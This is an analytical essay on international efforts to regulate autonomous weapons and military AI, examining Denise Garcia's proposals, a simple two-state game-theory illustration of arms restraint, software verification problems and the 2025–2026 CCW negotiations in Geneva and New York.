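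Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military AI in Washington, objects to the phrase "arms race". In a 2021 article he argued that it should describe rivals building up arms unusually fast in response to each other. AI took less than 1 per cent of American defence spending at the time. He considers AI a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. He still worries that fear of falling behind will push armies to field systems they have not tested properly. If he is right, rules on testing might do more good than limits on the number of weapons.

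### An illustration with two states

A simple example shows what has to be true for early restraint to work. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from Garcia. Two states each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to build autonomous weapons. Each state's payoff is as follows:

| | The other restrains | The other arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3 | 0 |
| **Arm** | 2 or 4 | 1 |

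Suppose first that arming while the other state restrains itself is worth 2. Let *p* be the chance that the other state restrains itself. Restraint is then worth 3*p* on average, and arming is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Restraint is at least as good as arming if *p* is at least one half, so it is stable once each state thinks the other is at least that likely to restrain itself.

In this version, acting early helps a great deal. Suppose both states already have the weapons and scrapping them costs half a point. Restraint is now worth 3*p* − 0.5, and each side has to be 75 per cent sure that the other will show restraint too. If scrapping costs a full point, each has to be certain. Secrecy also does damage by lowering *p*. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, similarly warns that hiding military AI programmes encourages rivals to assume the worst.

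Now suppose that a state gets 4 if it arms and the other does not. Arming is then worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, which is always one more than restraint. Trust no longer helps, because even a state that is sure of the other's restraint gains by arming. Only the risk of being caught can change the result. If a state that arms faces a penalty *F* with probability *d*, restraint is better only when *d* × *F* is greater than 1. A penalty of 4 is enough if inspectors catch more than a quarter of violations. If they catch one in twenty, the penalty must exceed 20.

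Garcia's premise that all states gain from controlling armaments fits the first version, while the Commission argued as if the second were true. In the second version, even a ban adopted before anyone had the weapons would collapse without verification. The payoff probably differs from one weapon to another.

### Inspecting software

Verification is hard because inspectors would mostly be checking code. A technician could install different software on a drone hours after an inspector examined it. Armies would also resist showing their code, because an enemy could learn from it how to fool the weapon. Trager notes that software is easy to copy, and he expects some states to refuse the intrusive monitoring that a guarantee of compliance would require.

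Investigators can sometimes find evidence after a strike, such as the missing antennas on the drones at Zaporizhzhia. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a more systematic method in a 2013 paper for ICRAC. Armed forces would keep a sealed record of each attack, including evidence of the operator's decision, and deposit a digital fingerprint that would reveal later tampering. Inspectors could then request the record of a suspicious strike to check whether a human had been in control, which matters more than whether the drone could have flown alone. The method would not stop a government from secretly preparing autonomous software for a major war.

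The 1972 convention banning biological weapons has no system of inspections or monitoring, and the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale. Trager nevertheless thinks it has probably reduced the weapons' influence, because scientists cannot admit to working on them and almost no government claims to have them. A ban on autonomous weapons might create a similar stigma, but he points out that powerful states found biological weapons easier to give up because they had more effective weapons.

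### How much time is left

In December 2025 Garcia warned that the window for governing military AI was closing because of "increasing integration and institutional entrenchment". She was writing mainly about software that analyses intelligence and recommends actions to commanders, but the warning applies equally to weapons. Wilkins (2026) reported in *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command* that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Congress in April 2026 that the military would soon have a command dedicated to autonomous warfare. A new command brings its own officers and budget requests, and people whose careers depend on the weapons. Wilkins also reported that the AI company Anthropic had lost a $200 million Pentagon contract after refusing to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Russia appears to have used autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

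Experts already disagreed about whether there was still time for preventive rules when Garcia first wrote. Crootof (2015) argued in *The Killer Robots Are Here* that autonomous weapons already existed. A year later Sauer wrote in the Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* that only precursors and demonstrators existed, which made autonomy a candidate for preventive arms control. The dispute is partly about definitions, since Crootof counts a ship's automatic gun as an autonomous weapon and Sauer considers it a precursor. But in 2026 it is hard to describe all autonomous weapons as future weapons, and banning them all would no longer be preventive in Altmann's sense.

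Prevention can still apply to parts of the category. Trager suggests letting a few states keep advanced autonomous weapons while stopping their spread to others, which would receive security guarantees in return. This follows the nuclear model and would keep the weapons from most of the world, but it gives up Garcia's aim of one rule for everyone. States could also forbid particular uses, such as using weapons to hunt people by stored profile, before armies come to depend on them. Such a ban would be narrow, like the one on blinding lasers, but an army fighting infantry might value these weapons far more than blinding lasers.

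Nuclear launch decisions are the most promising case. Garcia calls AI in nuclear command the gravest risk, and the Commission she criticised also wanted humans to make launch decisions. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty, and neither country can inspect the other's command systems. But a leader gains little from handing launch decisions to AI when a rival does not, so this looks more like the version of the example in which a country that arms alone gets 2.

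## How states are supposed to reach agreement

The American and Chinese presidents could agree about nuclear launches because neither gave up much. Garcia wants many more states to accept a much wider rule, and in *The AI Military Race* she explains how they might do so.

### Concepts and conditions

The book introduces three concepts. *Common good governance* is the result Garcia wants, in which governments and other bodies jointly create global public goods that benefit all peoples. *Transnational networked cooperation* is the way to produce it, with states, scientists, campaigners and international organisations working together across borders. *Humanity's security* is the purpose. Northeastern University's description of the book groups it with human dignity and respect for future generations, so a government that took this idea seriously would presumably ask whether a weapon makes people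 everywhere safer, not only its own citizens.

In economics, a public good is something people enjoy whether or not they helped to pay for it, such as clean air. Arms control has a similar drawback, because a state can benefit from other states' restraint while building weapons itself. Air can stay clean despite a few polluters, but one powerful state that cheats may lead all its rivals to rearm. So the concept explains why everyone would gain from a rule, but not why any particular state would follow it.

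Garcia's answer is a set of five conditions for cooperation, which Allison Pytlak lists in her review for Global Policy:

- Authoritative knowledge gives negotiators facts they can all accept, such as how often target-recognition software makes mistakes. Researchers supply it, as do organisations with long experience of war, such as the ICRC.
- Precautionary frameworks let states act before anyone has proved the harm. Only governments can adopt them.
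- Epistemic communities are networks of experts who share an understanding of a technical problem and whose advice officials trust. They bring the knowledge into ministries, as atmospheric chemists did before the ozone agreement. Garcia's own group, ICRAC, tries to do the same for autonomous weapons.
- Transnational advocacy networks, above all Stop Killer Robots, put pressure on governments in many countries at once.
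- Cooperation to promote urgency moves the subject up the diplomatic agenda. Sympathetic governments sponsor resolutions, and the heads of the UN and the ICRC make joint appeals.

The five conditions overlap, since it is hard to have authoritative knowledge without a community of experts. More seriously, none of them concerns what the strongest states want. Garcia presents the conditions as requirements, so if states failed to agree when most of them were present, it would show that something else is also needed but would not refute her.

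### The three pillars

Garcia (2023) builds a framework on three pillars in the book's concluding chapter, *A global framework to govern military AI*. One is an emerging norm that AI should serve peaceful uses, which includes a human-centred approach that considers future generations, the treatment of AI as a global common, and a new treaty on autonomous weapons. A second is a system of risk assessment and precautionary action, in which states would examine whether military AI could destabilise relations between the major powers. The third is a set of lessons from earlier cooperation on shared areas, such as the oceans, and on methods of warfare.

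The treaty is therefore one part of one pillar, although Pytlak considers it the book's central call to action. The idea of AI as a global common is harder to defend, because companies own the most capable AI models and the data centres that run them, whereas nobody owns the high seas. The second pillar also refers to a "common concern for humanity", which seems a better fit. In environmental law, states can treat a problem such as climate change as a common concern without claiming to own its causes jointly.

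Pytlak, who directs the cyber programme at the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, reviewed the book favourably in 2024. She thought Garcia covered the ethical, technical, legal and diplomatic sides about equally well and clearly explained difficult ideas such as meaningful human control. She especially liked Garcia's first-hand account of the negotiations. But she thought the focus on autonomous weapons may disappoint readers interested in military AI more widely, and that events might overtake the book. She also criticised Garcia for repeating her main concepts and sometimes presenting them differently. Pytlak once sat on the steering committee of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, so her praise for its cause is less informative than her criticism.

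### The record in Geneva and New York

Parties to the CCW agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal expert group has met since 2017. In 2021 the parties told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked it for "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group had until the end of 2026, and this was its first three-year mandate, according to the Dutch chair's briefing, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

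The number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft elements rose from 42 in September 2025 to 76 a year later, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots. Seventy of the 76 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. Automated Decision Research also counts 130 states that support a binding instrument in general, but that figure includes states outside the CCW and states that have not endorsed this particular text.

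The 76 states had endorsed versions of the text available up to the start of the final session, but it changed before the group adopted it. 谭 (2026) summarised a Washington Post investigation into the last day in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, written for the Xinhua news agency. According to that investigation, American and Russian diplomats got provisions deleted that would have required the weapons to work predictably and reliably, users to consider ethics, and a human to review targets chosen by AI before a strike. They did this behind closed doors, after campaigners had left the room. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits.

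The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told delegates (United Nations, 2026). 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists among the surviving elements a responsible human chain of command, limits on targets, duration and area, and measures against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement too readily. But the ICRC complained that the experts had only restated general principles and agreed on no prohibitions.

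In New York, states can vote on a draft resolution, first in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, and some weeks later in the full Assembly. Garcia reports 164 votes in favour of the first resolution on autonomous weapons, of December 2023, but that was the committee's count. The Assembly adopted it by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The 2024 resolution received 161 votes in committee and 166 in the Assembly. According to 日本時事新聞, the committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, on 29 October 2026 to back a call for CCW parties to move to negotiations.

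These totals have hardly moved in three years, but the United States has changed sides. It voted for the 2023 resolution and against the 2026 one, alongside Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. China abstained. Garcia's networks seem to have been good at gathering and keeping support among states that were already sympathetic, but they did not keep the support of the United States, which has the largest military budget.

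### "Negotiate" becomes "elaborate"

The CCW's Review Conference in November 2026 had to decide what would follow the expert group's expired mandate. 日本時事新聞 compares the main proposals with the final document:

| | Product | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria and six other states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
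| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Midway through the conference, the campaign's main figure came from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how little came of this support. The proposed "protocol" became a "framework protocol", which nobody could define, and then "an instrument". At about two in the morning on the last night, the experts' task in the text was still to "negotiate", and the text still mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone. Løvold works for Lex International, which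 wants a treaty, but the adopted wording matches this account.

The parties had already used the word "elaborate" in 2021, when the experts had to elaborate "possible measures". The experts must now draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. This is modest progress for five years' work. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a significant step forward, while the Swissinfo article *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) was less positive. The group must still adopt its report by consensus, so any one state can block a recommendation for a protocol in 2028.

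In a working paper of 4 November, quoted in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), American diplomats argued that states can adopt non-binding rules sooner than a treaty and update them more easily as technology changes. They said a treaty would create separate legal regimes, because it would bind only the states that ratified it. They also said that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate.

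The point about speed is reasonable, since ratification can take years. The point about separate regimes is weaker because it is partly circular. The rules would differ between states mainly because countries such as the United States stayed out.

Russia gave less explanation for its position. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia had announced no public position before the conference, although it had opposed binding rules in the past and, like the United States and Israel, considers existing humanitarian law sufficient. Its chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised him to accept negotiations of any kind. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported in September that India and Turkey also favour guidelines over a treaty. The obstacle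 is therefore not limited to the United States and Russia, although they did most of the rewriting.

Most of Garcia's five conditions were present in Geneva. Experts had studied the weapons for more than a decade, campaigners had organised worldwide, and the UN Secretary-General had asked for a treaty by 2026. The obvious exception was a precautionary framework, which opponents could refuse. The list is less useful as a plan because such a framework is close to the agreement that the conditions are supposed to bring about.

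### A treaty without the leading powers

Many critics of a ban object that broad support cannot bind the few states that matter most, and Garcia recognises the problem. In December 2025 she wrote that breakthroughs are hard in Geneva because decisions there require consensus. Moving to the General Assembly would include more countries and require only a two-thirds majority, she said, but might "fail to get the major military powers' buy-in". She doesn't say which forum she would choose, though she expects small states and middle powers to keep leading.

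Even a CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, so the choice is less stark than it looks. As of May 2026, 111 of the convention's 128 members had joined its protocol on blinding lasers. The United States and Russia can therefore shape a text by threatening to block it, then decline to ratify the result. In return, other states get only a chance that the leading powers will accept some agreement.

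Some governments think this chance is worth waiting for. The United States told the UN in an earlier submission that the Geneva group benefits from delegates with military, technical and legal experience. Japan argued in 2024 that rules will be effective only if countries with advanced technology take part. Its position is understandable, since China, Russia and North Korea are its neighbours and a treaty without them would restrict Japan but not them.

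The alternative is for willing states to write a treaty without the others, as supporters of the landmine ban did in 1997. It could prohibit more, because nobody would need to weaken it to satisfy Russia or the United States. Members could refuse to buy the banned weapons, host them or help an ally use them, which would shrink the market for manufacturers. However, the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and in 2025 five European members decided to leave it because they feared Russia.

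A treaty among willing states would probably do more to slow the spread of autonomous weapons than to stop the countries that are inventing them. It would not have kept the Russian drone away from Zaporizhzhia. This route looks better after November 2026 than before if Garcia mainly wants to keep the weapons out of the hands of most governments and their police, but it would put only indirect pressure on the leading military powers.

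### Norms that grow out of use

Garcia and most other supporters of a treaty expect states to agree on a norm and then bring their armies into line with it. Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, political scientists at the University of Southern Denmark, argue in a 2018 article and a later book that norms can also develop from military practice. As armies design, test and operate weapons, their routines come to seem normal, and people gradually accept those routines as the appropriate standard.

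Air-defence systems are the main example. For decades, crews have supervised automatic guns and missiles, sometimes with only seconds to intervene. An operator who sees little more than the machine's own assessment has poor grounds for overruling it. Because armies have long used such systems without much public debate, this weak supervision can come to be accepted as adequate human control. By the time diplomats try to define "human control", existing practice may already have set a low standard for it.

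The American working paper, for example, cites "State practice in using autonomy in weapon systems" as evidence that new prohibitions are unnecessary. Domestic rules matter too. According to Xinhua's account of the Washington Post investigation, the Pentagon is revising its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which contained provisions similar to those deleted in Geneva. If the new version drops them, American officers will train and buy equipment under looser standards well before the experts report in 2028.

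A defender of Garcia can reply that states sometimes reject an established practice. Armies had routinely laid landmines for decades before most governments banned them. Practice also helps create customary law only if states follow it because they believe the law requires or permits it, and most governments have told the UN that they want stricter rules.

The reply shows that a treaty could still raise the standard, but not that one will come in time. Bode and Huelss strengthen Garcia's case by giving another reason to act early, but they also make a strategy that concentrates on diplomats look incomplete. Someone would also need to influence the engineers, buyers and trainers who decide what an operator sees and how long the operator has to think.

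### Garcia's proposals since 2024

In September 2024, Garcia attended a summit in Seoul on responsible military AI, organised mainly by South Korea and the Netherlands. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the summit's Blueprint for Action, which emphasises human control and existing international law. Garcia said she had played "a very active role" in shaping the draft, according to Northeastern University's *World leaders want to rein in military AI applications*.

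The same article describes her aim as keeping humans "in the loop", as opposed to "outright banning the technology". That wording is the reporter's, so it doesn't necessarily mean Garcia has retreated from prohibition. In the next sentence, she complains about myths that are "delaying the process of a new treaty". The distinction also fits her book, in which she objects to letting an algorithm decide whom to target and kill but says that the use of autonomy by armed forces is not in itself the problem.

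The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, of which Garcia is a member, published its report *Responsible by Design* in 2025. Garcia cites the report in her December 2025 essay and adopts the idea in the report's title. Under this approach, developers would build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the earliest stage, and armies would maintain them for as long as they used the system. A procurement office might refuse a targeting system that gives its operator no time to examine a recommendation. The approach covers the decisions that concern Bode and Huelss, and a government can begin using it without waiting for Russia.

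The essay also calls for transparency, legal accountability, technical safeguards, oversight that includes people outside government, and confidence-building measures, which states use to reassure one another without giving up weapons. During the Cold War, states announced large military exercises in advance so that nobody would mistake one for an invasion. For AI, they might give notice that a navy is testing autonomous ships in a certain area, or set up a hotline for reporting drone malfunctions. Such measures would help most where governments arm out of fear, and least where a government expects to gain by being the only one to arm.

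These proposals seem to supplement a ban on autonomous weapons, mainly because they deal with a different technology. The essay is largely about software that advises commanders, which a treaty on autonomous weapons would leave mostly untouched because a person still makes the decision. In the same essay, Garcia discusses the Geneva talks as an attempt to create such a treaty and regrets that they have produced nothing binding. She had not dropped the idea of a ban in 2024, when she called for rules against killing outside human oversight.

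Still, her emphasis has changed. The framework at the end of the essay does not include a ban, and much of it could work through voluntary commitments. Garcia criticises the existing voluntary principles because countries "face no penalties for non-compliance", but she does not propose a penalty for a government that hides its tests or ignores the principle of responsibility by design. Under this framework, a government could announce its exercises, document its software and still deploy a drone that targets people who match a stored profile.
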